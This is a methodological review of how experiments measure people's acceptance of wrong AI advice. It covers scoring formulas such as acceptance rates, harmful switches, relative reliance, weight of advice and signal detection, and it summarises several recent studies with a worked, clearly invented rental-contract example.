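The paper reports that the public followed wrong AI advice in 9.0% of trials (143 of 1,592) and the cadets in 3.9% (20 of 516). These denominators almost certainly include the trials on which the AI was right, so the percentages are not the shares of wrong advice that people accepted. Each person saw five easy aircraft, and four of the nine experimental conditions involved AI advice. The expected number of easy trials with AI advice is therefore about 1,560 for the public (702 × 5 × 4/9) and 524 for the cadets, which is close to the paper's totals.

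For wrong AI advice alone, Kahn and colleagues' modelled rates were 18.2% for the public and 8.3% for the cadets. These rates still include trials on which the participant had already given the wrong answer. Because there were only two possible answers, the wrong advice on those trials matched the participant's answer and gave them no reason to change it. The paper's practice-round accuracy figures, 52% for the public and 77% for the cadets, allow a rough estimate of how often participants abandoned a right answer after wrong advice.

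| What the rate is a share of | Public | West Point cadets |
|---|---|---|
| All easy trials with AI advice, right or wrong | 9.0% | 3.9% |
| Easy trials with wrong AI advice | 18.2% | 8.3% |
| Those on which the first answer was right (rough estimate) | 35% | 11% |

The last row assumes that first answers were as accurate in the easy trials as in the practice trials. The practice trials had no time limit, so the true figures may be higher.

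The practice scores also make the comparison harder to interpret. The public got 52% right, hardly better than the 50% expected from guessing between two answers. Someone who is guessing has little reason to stick with their first answer when an adviser disagrees. The cadets could do the task, so they had more reason to keep their first answers. Kahn and colleagues still found a difference between the groups after adjusting for practice scores, but five practice trials are a crude measure of skill.

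The difference also doesn't show that military training protects people, because nobody assigned participants to West Point at random. The researchers also surveyed the public in 2022, before most people had used a chatbot, and the cadets in 2025. The cadets had a stronger background in AI, but in the researchers' model this background did not predict who followed wrong advice. Cadets changed their answers less often overall, after 14% of recommendations compared with 23% for the public, so some of their resistance to wrong advice may be a general reluctance to change their minds.

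The paper also reports that people rejected correct advice far more often than they followed wrong advice, in 45.1% of trials for the public and 44.4% for the cadets. These percentages have the same denominators as the earlier ones, and the count has a further problem. Two of the four AI conditions gave correct advice, so the public should have had roughly 800 such trials. The paper counts 718 of them, about nine in ten, as rejections. That count probably includes everyone who did not switch, even people whose first answer was already right and who therefore had nothing to reject. The comparison therefore doesn't show that people lean towards distrusting AI.

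Kahn and colleagues also varied the label. Describing the advice as coming from an AI system rather than a human analyst made no reliable difference in either group. But cadets were nearly twice as likely to switch when they read that the adviser had been extensively tested and trained than when they read that it was still being tested. This fits the idea that a label influences people partly by implying how accurate the adviser is.

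### Changes that would have happened anyway

In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts, most with over 15 years of experience, to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images. The experts judged the images on their own and then, two weeks later, judged them again with estimates from an AI model. The errors came from the model itself, which the researchers had trained on one set of images. They took most of the test images from other sources, and the model's estimates were seriously off on about half of the test images.

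The researchers counted an estimate as right if it fell on the same side of 25% as the true value. That threshold is the share of tumour cells that a sample needs for one common type of DNA sequencing. Of the 560 estimates that the experts made with the AI's help, 38 (about 7%) had changed from right to wrong in line with a wrong AI estimate, and 29 had changed from wrong to right in line with a correct one.

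The 7%, like the West Point figures, is a share of all aided answers. Only an expert who had been right and then saw a wrong AI estimate could change in this way, so the rate among those cases must be higher. Rosbach and colleagues note that their figure falls within the 6% to 11% range in Goddard's review.

They describe the 38 as errors that would have been unlikely without the AI, but their design can't establish this. Experts estimate these percentages by eye and often disagree with one another. An expert who says 27% one week could easily say 23% two weeks later with no advice at all, and that change would cross the threshold. Because no group repeated the task without the AI, nobody knows how many of the 38 changes, or of the 29 improvements, would have happened anyway. The West Point experiment has a similar gap. Participants who got no recommendation couldn't revise their answers,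 so the researchers couldn't measure how often people change their minds unprompted. Adding a group that answers twice without advice fills this gap and takes little extra work.

The choice of outcome matters too. On the threshold measure, the AI seems to have done slightly more harm than good, with 38 changes for the worse and 29 for the better. But the experts' estimates were closer to the true percentages when they had the AI. Their average error fell from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points with no time limit, and from 15.3 to 12.2 with ten seconds. Some of this improvement may come from practice, since everyone did the unaided round first.

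An estimate on a scale can also move part of the way towards the advice, which a count of switches misses. In the researchers' statistical model of the experts' final estimates, the experts' own earlier estimates had a weight of 0.55 and the AI's had a weight of 0.44. The 0.44 may overstate the AI's influence, because a second look without the AI would also have brought some experts closer to the truth, and therefore closer to the AI's estimate wherever the AI was right.

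Time pressure did not change the number of harmful switches, which was 19 both with and without the countdown. But the final estimates in those cases were off by an average of 27.8 points with the countdown, compared with 19.4 without it. With only 19 cases in each condition, this is weak evidence that time pressure makes the errors worse.

### How asking first changes the result

The main drawback of asking people to answer before they see the advice is that it may change how they treat the advice. Once they have committed to an answer, changing it means admitting a mistake. Working out an answer also gives them something to check the advice against. Both effects would make them accept fewer errors than if they saw the aid's answer first. In ordinary use they usually do see it first, and someone who asks a chatbot a question may never form an opinion of their own.

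The existing results fit this suspicion but don't prove it. Rosbach and colleagues found the pathologists reluctant to accept AI estimates that contradicted their first judgement, whether or not the AI was right. They also cite Soll and Larrick (2009), who found that people typically moved only about 30% of the way from their own estimate towards an adviser's. The 18.2% for the public in the aircraft experiment is far below the 65% of wrong directives that Skitka's students followed without answering first. But the tasks, aids and participants were all different, so we can't tell how much of the gap comes from asking first. Kahn and colleagues also note that people who keep their first answer may be confident in it rather than distrustful of the aid.

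Asking first can distort results in other ways. People who know that help is coming may put less effort into their first answer, which makes it a poor substitute for an unaided baseline. Others may take the second question as a hint to reconsider, and switch more than they otherwise would. A long gap between the answers, like the two weeks in the pathology study, weakens people's commitment to their first answer but gives answers more time to change for reasons unrelated to the advice.

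An experimenter can measure the effect of asking first by randomly assigning people either to answer before seeing the advice or to see it immediately, with the same planted errors in both groups. If the people who answered first end up with fewer of the aid's wrong answers, asking them first has reduced acceptance. That effect would be useful in a workplace procedure, and some researchers have tried asking first as a remedy. But it would also make a study that asks first underestimate how often people accept errors in ordinary use, so the estimate would need correcting.

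In the invented rental-contract experiment, the experimenter asks all 200 participants to answer each question before they see the assistant's recommendation. If they do as well as the people in the norming test, about 700 of their first answers to the questions with planted errors will be right, and only those can change from right to wrong. If far fewer are right, the participants were probably saving their effort for the second answer.

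She also recruits another 100 people who see each recommendation immediately and answer only once. Their 500 answers to the same five questions will show whether asking for an answer before showing the recommendation lowers the acceptance rate. In the norming test, she had let people answer each question a second time without a recommendation, so she knows how often people abandon a right answer when the assistant isn't involved.

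## Turning responses into a score

Depending on the formula, the same set of responses can give an overreliance rate of 13% or 51%. The invented rental-contract experiment shows how this happens. Suppose its 1,000 responses to wrong advice come out like this:

| First answer | Responses | Switch to the assistant's wrong answer | Final answers that match the assistant's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 700 | 210 | 210 |
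| Wrong, but not the assistant's answer | 180 | 90 | 90 |
| Wrong, and the same as the assistant's | 120 | 0 | 120 |
| Total | 1,000 | 300 | 420 |

Nobody makes any other change.

### Acceptance, harmful switches and accuracy loss

The acceptance rate is the simplest score:

acceptance rate = final answers that match the aid's wrong answer ÷ all responses to wrong advice

In this example, the rate is 420 ÷ 1,000, or 42%. The experimenter can calculate it without asking for a first answer, so it also works when people see the advice immediately. But it includes 120 answers from people who had chosen the assistant's wrong answer before seeing the advice.

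The harmful switch rate leaves these people out:

harmful switch rate = changes from the right answer to the aid's wrong answer ÷ right first answers that met wrong advice

This gives 210 ÷ 700, or 30%. It also leaves out the 90 responses that changed from one wrong answer to another, although those participants followed the assistant just as much. The kind of people it counts also differs from item to item. On a hard question, the few who start with the right answer tend to know the subject well, so the rate may be low even if most people would follow the assistant on any question.

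The experimenter should also subtract the changes people make without advice. If 2% of the right answers in the norming test changed to the assistant's wrong answer on the second attempt, the advice would account for about 28 of the 30 points.

Accuracy loss measures the damage to performance:

accuracy loss = unaided accuracy − aided accuracy, both on the planted-error items

Without the assistant, people get 70% of these questions right. With it, 490 of the 1,000 final answers (49%) are right, so accuracy falls by 21 points. This loss can't exceed the unaided accuracy. If only 20% of people can answer a question unaided, the loss is at most 20 points even if everyone accepts the assistant's wrong answer. A small loss may therefore only mean that the question was hard.

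Scoring answers only as right or wrong can also hide a change in how often people admit they don't know. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) compares people with and without access to AI advice. In one of its experiments, access lowered the share of correct answers by about 18 percentage points and the share of "I don't know" answers by about 16. If the accuracy figure counts every question, the share of wrong answers must have risen by about 34 points. This matters because a tenant who says he doesn't know his notice period is more likely to look it up than one who is confidently wrong. Experiments that offer a "don't know" option should therefore report those answers separately.

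### Why people without AI can look overreliant

Some researchers count every wrong answer on an item the AI got wrong as overreliance. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) did this in *AI Knows Best?*, and their control condition shows a problem with it. They asked 47 trained tutors and 48 people recruited online through Prolific to judge whether a tutor's praise for a student was effective. Each participant judged 20 examples in each of five conditions. One condition showed no AI output, and the other four showed GPT-4's verdict, either alone or with an explanation in text, highlighting or both. The researchers chose the examples so that GPT-4 was wrong on four of the 20.

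| Wrong answers where the AI was wrong | Tutors | Prolific participants |
|---|---|---|
| No AI verdict shown | 51.6% | 53.6% |
| AI verdict shown, no explanation | 66.0% | 75.5% |

By this measure, people overrelied on GPT-4 more than half the time even when they saw no verdict from it. They were wrong that often because the examples were hard. On the examples that GPT-4 judged correctly, the same people were wrong only 25.1% (tutors) and 22.3% (Prolific participants) of the time without help. So GPT-4 tended to fail on examples that people also got wrong.

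People often make the same mistake as an AI without seeing its answer. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed ten datasets on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting deepfakes. In cases where one person was right and the AI was wrong, a second person working without AI gave the same answer as the AI more than half the time.

Subtracting the control condition's error rate gives a fairer estimate for the tutoring study. Seeing the AI's verdict raised the error rate by 14.4 percentage points for tutors and 21.9 for Prolific participants. These increases can only come from answers that would otherwise have been right, which made up 48.4% of tutors' answers and 46.4% of Prolific participants'. Dividing each increase by that share suggests the verdict turned about 30% of the tutors' right answers into wrong ones, and 47% of the Prolific participants'. This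 assumes that a wrong verdict never led anyone to the right answer.

Berger and colleagues use much the same correction for datasets without first answers:

share who switch = (aided agreement − unaided agreement) ÷ (1 − unaided agreement)

"Agreement" means the share of answers that match the aid's. In the rental experiment, 12% of answers matched the assistant's errors before the advice and 42% did afterwards, so the formula gives 30 ÷ 88, or 34%. A direct count gives the same result, since 300 of the 880 responses that first disagreed with the assistant switched to its answer. The experimenter can therefore use the formula for the 100 extra participants who see the recommendations immediately and so give no answer beforehand.

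Berger and colleagues apply the formula to each case separately and set negative results to zero. This can inflate the average when few people judge each case, because positive results due to chance still count but negative ones do not.

### Relative self-reliance and relative AI reliance

All the scores so far concern wrong advice. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, proposed a pair of scores that covers right advice too. Both require a first answer. *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) sets out the formulas, which in words are:

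relative self-reliance (RSR) = right first answers that are still right after wrong advice ÷ right first answers that met wrong advice

relative AI reliance (RAIR) = wrong first answers corrected after right advice ÷ wrong first answers that met right advice

In the rental experiment, participants kept 490 of 700 right answers after seeing wrong advice, so RSR is 70%. If everyone who abandons a right answer switches to the aid's answer, RSR equals 100% minus the harmful switch rate.

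RAIR uses the 3,000 responses to the other 15 questions, on which the assistant was right. Suppose participants' initial answers were right in 2,250 of these responses and wrong in 750, and that participants switched to the assistant's answer in 450 of the 750. RAIR is then 60%. The final answer matches the assistant's in 2,700 of the 3,000 responses, so participants accept 90% of its correct advice.

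Schemmer and colleagues leave out cases in which a person's first answer already matches the advice. If the person keeps that answer, nobody can tell whether they relied on the aid or on themselves. If they change it, they are not relying on the aid. Schemmer and colleagues also argue that leading a doctor to abandon a correct diagnosis is ethically different from repeating a mistake the doctor had already made.

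Both scores ignore the effect of the assistant agreeing with a participant's first answer. The 120 responses that shared the assistant's error appear in neither RSR nor RAIR. If the assistant's agreement discouraged those participants from checking, that is automation bias too. To detect it, the experimenter would need a group that answers twice without advice.

Combining RSR and RAIR into a single score can hide an effect of the aid's design, because a design can raise one and lower the other. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) reports that explanations containing examples raised RAIR compared with explanations that pointed to features of the case, and lowered RSR compared with no explanation. The examples made people more willing to accept both good and bad advice.

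People can raise a combined score for appropriate reliance just by following an aid more, if the aid is right more often than it is wrong. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding explanations raised such a score by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But participants overrode wrong advice no more often with explanations (37.7%) than without (40.0%), and the paper warns against concluding that explanations helped people tell right advice from wrong.

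### Numerical answers

When the answer is a number, people often move part of the way towards the advice. Weight of advice measures how far:

weight of advice = |final answer − first answer| ÷ |advice − first answer|

Suppose a tenant guesses she will get back £400 of her deposit, the assistant estimates £800, and she settles on £500. She has moved £100 of a possible £400, so the weight is 0.25. A weight of 0 means she ignored the advice, and 1 means she adopted it. Soll and Larrick found that people typically move about 30% of the way, which is a weight of about 0.3.

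The formula fails if the first answer equals the advice, because it then divides by zero, and it is unreliable when the two are close. Someone who starts at £790, hears £800 and ends at £780 gets a weight of 1, the same as if they had adopted the advice, although they moved away from it. Without the absolute-value signs, the weight is −1, which shows the move in the wrong direction. The mean weight can also be misleading. If half of the participants ignore the advice and half adopt it, the mean is 0.5, although nobody compromised. The experimenter should therefore look at the spread of weights and calculate them separately for right and wrong advice.

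### Discrimination and willingness to accept

A person may accept many errors because she can't tell good advice from bad, or because she accepts nearly everything. Signal detection theory, which researchers also use to study searches for rare targets, gives each tendency its own number. In the version that Berger and colleagues use, accepting right advice is a "hit" and accepting wrong advice is a "false alarm". If *H* and *F* are the two rates,

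d′ = z(*H*) − z(*F*)

c = −½ × [z(*H*) + z(*F*)]

The function z turns a percentage into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% becomes about −1. *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) describes d′ as the distance between the centres of two such curves, here one for right advice and one for wrong advice. When d′ is 0, the person accepts right and wrong advice equally often. The criterion, c, is negative for people who lean towards accepting advice and positive for those who lean towards rejecting it.

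Participants in the rental experiment accept 90% of right advice and 42% of wrong advice. Since z(0.90) is 1.28 and z(0.42) is −0.20,

d′ = 1.28 − (−0.20) = 1.48

c = −½ × (1.28 − 0.20) = −0.54

They accept right advice much more readily than wrong advice, and overall they lean towards accepting. Someone who accepted 70% of both right and wrong advice would have almost the same c, −0.52, but a d′ of 0. Training people to be more suspicious might raise c without changing d′, in which case they would reject more wrong advice but also more right advice.

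These numbers are a limited measure of how people use advice, because people who know about rental contracts will often give answers that match right advice and differ from wrong advice without seeing either. Of the participants' first answers, given before any advice, 75% matched the assistant's right answers and 12% matched its wrong ones.

| Rates used | Right advice | Wrong advice | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
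| First answers, before any advice | 75% | 12% | 1.85 | 0.25 |
| Final answers | 90% | 42% | 1.48 | −0.54 |
| Switches, where the first answer disagreed | 60% | 34% | 0.66 | 0.08 |

Participants' d′ therefore fell after they saw the recommendations. The assistant still raised their accuracy over all 20 questions from 74% to 80%, because it led them to correct 450 wrong answers and abandon 210 correct ones.

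Berger and colleagues count only the cases in which the participant's first answer disagreed with the advice, as in the last row. This comes closer to measuring how well people judge advice, and the participants do rather poorly on it. Their apparent tendency to accept advice also disappears. Values of d′ or c from two papers are comparable only if they were calculated from the same kinds of rates.

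In the ten datasets that Berger and colleagues reanalysed, people adopted right advice that contradicted them in 34% of cases, and rejected wrong advice that contradicted them in 80%. Taken at face value, these averages give a d′ of about 0.4 and a c of about 0.6. People judged the advice poorly, but mostly they kept their own answers. This lowered their accuracy, because the AI was right 77% of the time. A negative c, which means leaning towards acceptance, improves the results when an aid is more accurate than the person using it, and a neutral c is best when the two are about equally accurate.

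### Rival definitions

In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) searched for experiments that used observed behaviour to measure whether people relied on AI appropriately. They found 22 that met their criteria, most of them published between 2023 and 2025. Thirteen reported overreliance, ten reported relative AI reliance (RAIR) and nine reported relative self-reliance (RSR). Sixteen reported accuracy, which doesn't show whether a person was right because of the AI or in spite of it. Raees and Papangelis conclude that researchers have not agreed on which metrics to use.

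The experiments define appropriate reliance in three ways. Ten judged it by the final answer alone, counting reliance as appropriate if the person ended up right and as overreliance if both the AI and the person were wrong. Ten used the approach of Schemmer and colleagues. The other two asked whether the technology's influence on the person was beneficial or detrimental. The 120 responses that shared the assistant's error from the start count as overreliance under the first definition, drop out of the second, and count as "detrimental reliance" under the third.

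The same term can refer to different calculations. In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026), "advice acceptance" means changing one's answer to the AI's, so a participant who had already chosen that answer scores zero. Schemmer and colleagues use the same phrase for following AI advice in general. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) defines reliance as the chance of choosing the AI's answer when the person's own answer differs from it. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) calls a similar measure the "switch fraction" and pools right and wrong advice. The overreliance formula in Raees and Papangelis's appendix divides harmful switches by all first answers that disagreed with the AI. If those include answers that disagreed with right advice, the denominator for the rental experiment is 1,630.

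| What the experimenter counts | As a share of | Rental experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Any wrong final answer | All responses to wrong advice | 51% |
| Final answers that match the assistant's | All responses to wrong advice | 42% |
| Switches to the assistant's answer | First answers that disagreed with wrong advice | 34% |
| Switches to the assistant's answer | All responses to wrong advice | 30% |
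| Switches from right to wrong | Right first answers that met wrong advice | 30% |
| Switches from right to wrong | First answers that disagreed with any advice | 13% |

The two figures of 30% agree only by coincidence. The same appendix inverts the formula for weight of advice, putting the distance to the advice in the numerator, so anyone who copied it would give the highest scores to people who barely moved. If experimenters publish the raw counts, as in the table at the start of this section, readers can avoid these problems and calculate whichever score they prefer.

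All of these measures assume that the aid gives one answer, which the person either accepts or rejects. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, argue that this assumption fails with language models. A chatbot's reply may be partly right, people can accept its reasoning but not its recommendation, and its influence may build up over many turns. For writing tasks, they suggest measuring how much of the model's text remains in the person's final draft. But this measure also counts correct text, which does no harm when copied. An experimenter who plants specific false statements in the reply can count how many reach the final draft, which gives something close to an acceptance rate.

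### Allowing for people and items

The 42% acceptance rate comes from 1,000 responses. If they were independent, like coin tosses, its standard error would be 1.6 percentage points. (The standard error is roughly how far an estimate typically falls from the true value by chance.) But the responses come from only 200 people, and someone who follows one wrong recommendation is more likely to follow the next. They also cover only five questions, and some of the planted errors will be more convincing than others.

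The second problem is that the average acceptance rate depends on which of the assistant's mistakes the experimenter chose. Suppose the rates on five questions are 27%, 35%, 42%, 49% and 57%, for an average of 42%. The spread among them implies a standard error of about 5 points, three times what it would be if all responses were treated as independent. Recruiting more participants would hardly reduce it. The larger standard error applies if the experimenter wants to generalize to the assistant's other mistakes, but she can ignore the differences between questions if she cares only about these five.

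Researchers usually handle both problems with a mixed model, a regression that estimates how much people and items vary as well as the effect of interest. A simple one for acceptance has the form

log-odds of accepting = overall level + effect of the condition + this person's tendency + this item's pull

The log-odds is a rescaled probability that keeps predictions between 0% and 100%. The model treats the people and the items as samples from larger populations, so its margin of error allows for the chance of having drawn unusual ones. Berger and colleagues fitted models of this family, which allowed for differences between cases or, when they compared skill levels, between people. Five planted errors give any model little information about how errors vary, so the experimenter would do better to prepare 20 and give each participant a different five.

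### One person's score

Each participant meets only five planted errors, so an individual's acceptance rate is very imprecise. If a person's true rate is *p* and the experimenter plants *n* errors,

standard error = √(*p* × (1 − *p*) ÷ *n*)

With an acceptance rate (*p*) of 42% and five planted errors per person (*n*), the standard error of one person's score is about 22 percentage points. For someone who accepts two of the five errors, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 5% to 85%.

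Chance alone would make equally careful people score very differently. If all 200 participants had a 42% chance of accepting each of the five planted errors, about 13 of them would reject all five and about 21 would accept at least four. An experimenter who labeled the first group careful and the second careless would be mistaking chance for a real difference between people.

The tutoring study shows the same thing in real data. When tutors saw the AI's verdict without an explanation, their scores had a standard deviation of 21 points. With only four errors per tutor, chance would produce about 24 points even if the tutors were all alike, so these scores are almost useless for telling who was more careful. Averaged over all five conditions, which had 20 errors in total, the scores had a standard deviation of 16.5 points, while chance would produce only about 11. Tutors do seem to differ,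 but it took 20 errors to detect this. Part of the difference is skill at the task, since the average includes the condition without AI.

Real differences between participants can show up with fewer planted errors if they are large enough. Nearly a quarter of Skitka's 40 aided students followed all six wrong directives, whereas only about 3 would have done so if every student had the average 65% chance of following each one.

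Calculating d′ for one person is also difficult because many people accept none or all of five errors, and z is infinite at 0% and 100%. A common remedy is to add half a response to the count and one to the total, as in *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026), which tested whether people could tell AI teammates from human ones. A participant who accepts all five errors then has a rate of 5.5 ÷ 6, or 92%, and one who accepts all 15 correct answers has a rate of 15.5 ÷ 16, or 97%. But a participant who does both has not distinguished correct answers from errors, and still gets a d′ of 0.48, only because there were more correct answers than errors. With so few errors, it is safer to estimate d′ for the whole group.

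The best way to make individual scores more precise is to plant more errors. Reducing the standard error to 10 points takes about 25 planted errors, or 100 questions per person at the rental experiment's error rate. The change in one person's score between two sessions is even harder to measure, because both scores contain sampling error. With five planted errors in each session, the standard error of the change is about 31 points.

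## How often people accept wrong AI answers, and what changes the rate

Researchers have reported that people accept from under 10% to about 80% of wrong AI answers. One of the highest rates comes from an experiment in which people could choose whether to consult a chatbot.

### A chatbot that people could ignore

*Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) reports three experiments with 1,372 people in total. Each participant tried seven puzzles adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test, whose questions tempt people into a quick wrong answer. In the best-known example, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

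Most participants had ChatGPT (running GPT-4o) beside the question and could choose whether to consult it. Hidden instructions made it give the right answer to some questions and the tempting wrong answer to others, at random and always with a short justification. The first experiment took place in a university laboratory, where 238 people had the chatbot and 121 didn't.

| | No chatbot | Chatbot right | Chatbot wrong |
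|---|---|---|---|
| Participant opened the chat | – | 54.4% | 52.8% |
| Participant followed its answer after opening the chat | – | 92.7% | 79.8% |
| Correct answers, whether or not the participant opened the chat | 45.8% | 71.0% | 31.5% |

The 79.8% covers only the questions on which participants chose to open the chat, and that choice was not random. People who trusted AI more opened it more often, and people probably also opened it when they were stuck and had little basis for doubting its answer. If Shaw and Nave had shown everyone the wrong answers, the people who preferred to work alone would probably have rejected more of them. Participants consulted the chatbot and followed it on 42% of all the questions on which it would have given a wrong answer (52.8% × 79.8%).

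Some of the people who followed a wrong answer would have made the same mistake alone. The chatbot gave wrong answers that already tempt people, and participants without it got 54% of the questions wrong. The experiment has no answers from before people saw the chatbot's, so its effect has to be estimated from the unaided group. Accuracy was 45.8% in that group and 31.5% when the chatbot was wrong, a loss of 14.3 points over all questions. If the whole loss came from the 52.8% of questions on which people opened the chat, they lost about 27 points on those questions. They got at most 20.2% of them right, so alone they would have got at most about 47% right. On that assumption, people who opened the chat lost at least 57% of the answers they would otherwise have got right.

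The chatbot also made people more confident. Participants who had it rated their confidence at 77% on average, compared with 65% for those without it, even though about half of its answers were wrong. Participants who happened to get more wrong answers from the chatbot were not reliably less confident.

Across all three experiments, people who opened the chat followed 73.2% of wrong answers. They rejected the answer and solved the puzzle 19.7% of the time, and rejected it but still got the puzzle wrong 7.1% of the time. Shaw and Nave call following a wrong answer "cognitive surrender". The 73.2% is lower than the 79.8% because it averages over groups who worked under different conditions:

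| Group | Wrong answers followed after opening the chat |
|---|---|
| First experiment | 79.8% |
| Second experiment, no time limit | 74.6% |
| Second experiment, 30 seconds per question | 72.3% |
| Third experiment, ordinary conditions | 80.0% |
| Third experiment, with payment and feedback | 57.7% |

The simple average of these five figures is 72.9%. (The pooled figure also includes a small online sample.) The group with payment and feedback lowers the average the most, so the overall rate would have been lower if that group had been larger. For people working under ordinary conditions, 75% to 80% is the better summary.

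### Questions the AI gets wrong

Shaw and Nave's participants could work out the answers by thinking, but the questions Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro used depend mostly on memory. In the five experiments of *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, they asked 3,132 people six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. Participants could always decline to answer. The researchers chose these details because they expected there to be little online text about them, so a language model would probably make something up. The model they used, Step 3.5 Flash, got nearly every question wrong.

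Among participants with no money at stake, those without AI got 27.5% of the questions right and those with it got 9.2%. Access to the AI therefore cost people about two thirds of the answers they would have got right. "I don't know" answers, which included blanks, nearly vanished. Depending on the experiment, they made up 17% to 44% of answers without AI and 1% to 6% with it. The third experiment shows where those answers went:

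| Answers, with no money at stake | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 28% | 11% |
| "I don't know" | 32% | 2% |
| Wrong (the remainder) | 40% | 87% |

In one experiment, people also rated their confidence in each answer from 0 to 100. The average was 29.6 without AI and 75.9 with it. People without AI also gave fewer "I don't know" answers than in any other experiment, perhaps because rating their confidence encouraged them to guess.

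Selection matters less here than in the puzzle experiments because few people avoided the AI's answer. In the third film experiment, participants with no money at stake asked for it on an average of 5.3 of the six questions. In the fourth, the AI's answer appeared automatically, and the results were similar, with 7% of participants' answers right and 1% "I don't know".

These figures are a poor guide to ordinary use, because the researchers chose questions that their AI would get wrong. They also tried GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, which all failed the hardest question but often got the others right. Participants who deferred just as readily to one of those models might have done better than people working alone, and answering instead of saying "I don't know" would then have mostly helped them. Marcoccia and colleagues acknowledge that they have not tested whether people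 say "I don't know" as rarely when the AI is usually right.

Because the AI was nearly always wrong, the experiments also can't show whether people can tell its right answers from its wrong ones. Someone who believes every answer could get the same score as someone who believes only the plausible ones.

### Checking figures in a table

People accept fewer errors when the evidence is in front of them and they know how to read it. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 online workers to check greenhouse gas figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. Each screen showed a table from a report and the AI's figure for a given year and category of emissions, and the participant marked the figure as correct or incorrect. The researchers wrote the errors themselves, modelling them on mistakes that language models make in this task. Each participant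 checked ten figures, and the scores covered the last seven, four of which were wrong.

In one experiment, the acceptance rate depended on the kind of error. Participants accepted 18% of spelling errors such as confused digits, and about 23% of figures taken from the wrong year or category. They accepted 69% of errors that required them to understand the rules for what counts as a company's emissions, although those rules were on the screen.

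Beck and colleagues also showed half of the participants three wrong figures first, and the other half three right ones. This made no meaningful difference to how people treated the next seven figures. Earlier work, such as a 2021 experiment by Nourani and colleagues, had found that people relied more on a system when they saw its strengths before its weaknesses. Beck's participants may not have needed to rely on a first impression, because they could check every figure against the table. Some may also have missed the early errors, since nobody pointed them out.

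Half of the participants had to type in the right figure whenever they marked one as wrong, while the rest only had to tick a box. Those who had to type corrections objected less often, so they accepted more of the errors but also rejected fewer correct figures. Their overall accuracy was 68%, compared with 66% for the others, and there was no difference after adjusting for other factors. The extra work seems to have made people less ready to object without making them worse at telling correct figures from incorrect ones. Beck and colleagues emphasise the accepted errors, but avoiding needless objections would have mattered more if the AI had been right nine times out of ten.

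In Beck's experiment, attitudes to AI predicted performance better than age, sex or ethnicity did. About 1,200 of the participants had answered a questionnaire about AI and automation a week earlier, and those with a favourable view accepted more errors and were less accurate. Shaw and Nave found much the same for trust in AI, but Beck's result is more convincing because Shaw and Nave asked about trust after the puzzles, when people may have been describing what they had just done.

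Pearson, Dror and colleagues (2026), in *Examining human reliance on artificial intelligence in decision making*, found a similar pattern when 295 people tried to tell photographs of real faces from synthetic ones. Participants with more positive attitudes to AI were worse at telling the faces apart when they believed their guidance came from an AI. Trust in people made no difference among participants who believed the guidance came from people.

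These experiments don't show that sceptics do better with an aid that is usually right. The guidance in Pearson's experiment was wrong half the time, and so were about half of the chatbot's answers in Shaw and Nave's. In Beck's, four of the seven scored figures were wrong, and the sceptics also rejected more of the correct ones. Suspicion helps when half of the advice is wrong, but if only 5% were wrong, the sceptics' needless corrections might well outnumber the errors they caught.

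### Paying for accuracy

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick reported in 2000 that people made fewer automation errors when they were accountable for accuracy. Recent experiments with financial incentives for accuracy have had mixed results.

Beck and colleagues offered half their participants a £0.75 bonus if they finished among the most accurate 10%. The bonus had no meaningful effect. It was small, most people could not win it, and many participants may already have been doing their best.

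Payment for each answer seems to work better. In three of the film experiments, some participants earned $0.10 for each right answer, lost $0.10 for each wrong one and got nothing for "I don't know". In Shaw and Nave's third experiment, some participants earned $0.20 and a ticket in a $20 lottery for each right answer. They also learned immediately whether each answer was right. The table compares accuracy without AI and with wrong AI answers. The "share lost" columns give the drop as a percentage of accuracy without AI.

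| Experiment | No payment | Share lost | Payment | Share lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Films, second | 28% → 10% | 64% | 33% → 17% | 48% |
| Films, third | 28% → 11% | 61% | 27% → 16% | 41% |
| Films, fourth | 27% → 7% | 74% | 27% → 14% | 48% |
| Puzzles, third | 42.4% → 30.7% | 28% | 64.2% → 45.5% | 29% |

In the film experiments, having money at stake reduced the harm from wrong AI answers but did not eliminate it. When participants could choose whether to see the AI's answer, those with money at stake asked for it less often (4.5 times out of six instead of 5.3 in the third experiment). They might have looked up answers elsewhere, which the researchers did not record. But participants without AI had the same incentive to do so, and payment did not make them more accurate in the third and fourth experiments. (One sentence in the paper states that payment helped when AI was unavailable,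 but the figures show the reverse.)

In Shaw and Nave's experiment, payment and feedback more than doubled the share of wrong answers that people rejected after opening the chat, from 20.0% to 42.3%. But people working without the chatbot improved just as much. With or without payment and feedback, the chatbot's mistakes lowered participants' accuracy by about the same proportion compared with working alone. People may have rejected more wrong answers mainly because they were solving more puzzles. This comparison is rough because each participant answered only one question without the chatbot, and the margin of error is wide enough to include a moderate benefit from payment and feedback. The experiment also can't separate the effect of payment from that of feedback.

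### Time pressure

Shaw and Nave's second experiment offers little evidence that people follow fewer wrong answers when they have more time to think. People who opened the chat followed 72.3% of wrong answers with 30 seconds per question and 74.6% with no limit. They also followed fewer right answers with the time limit (67.4% instead of 80.3%), and some may have run out of time to type a reply.

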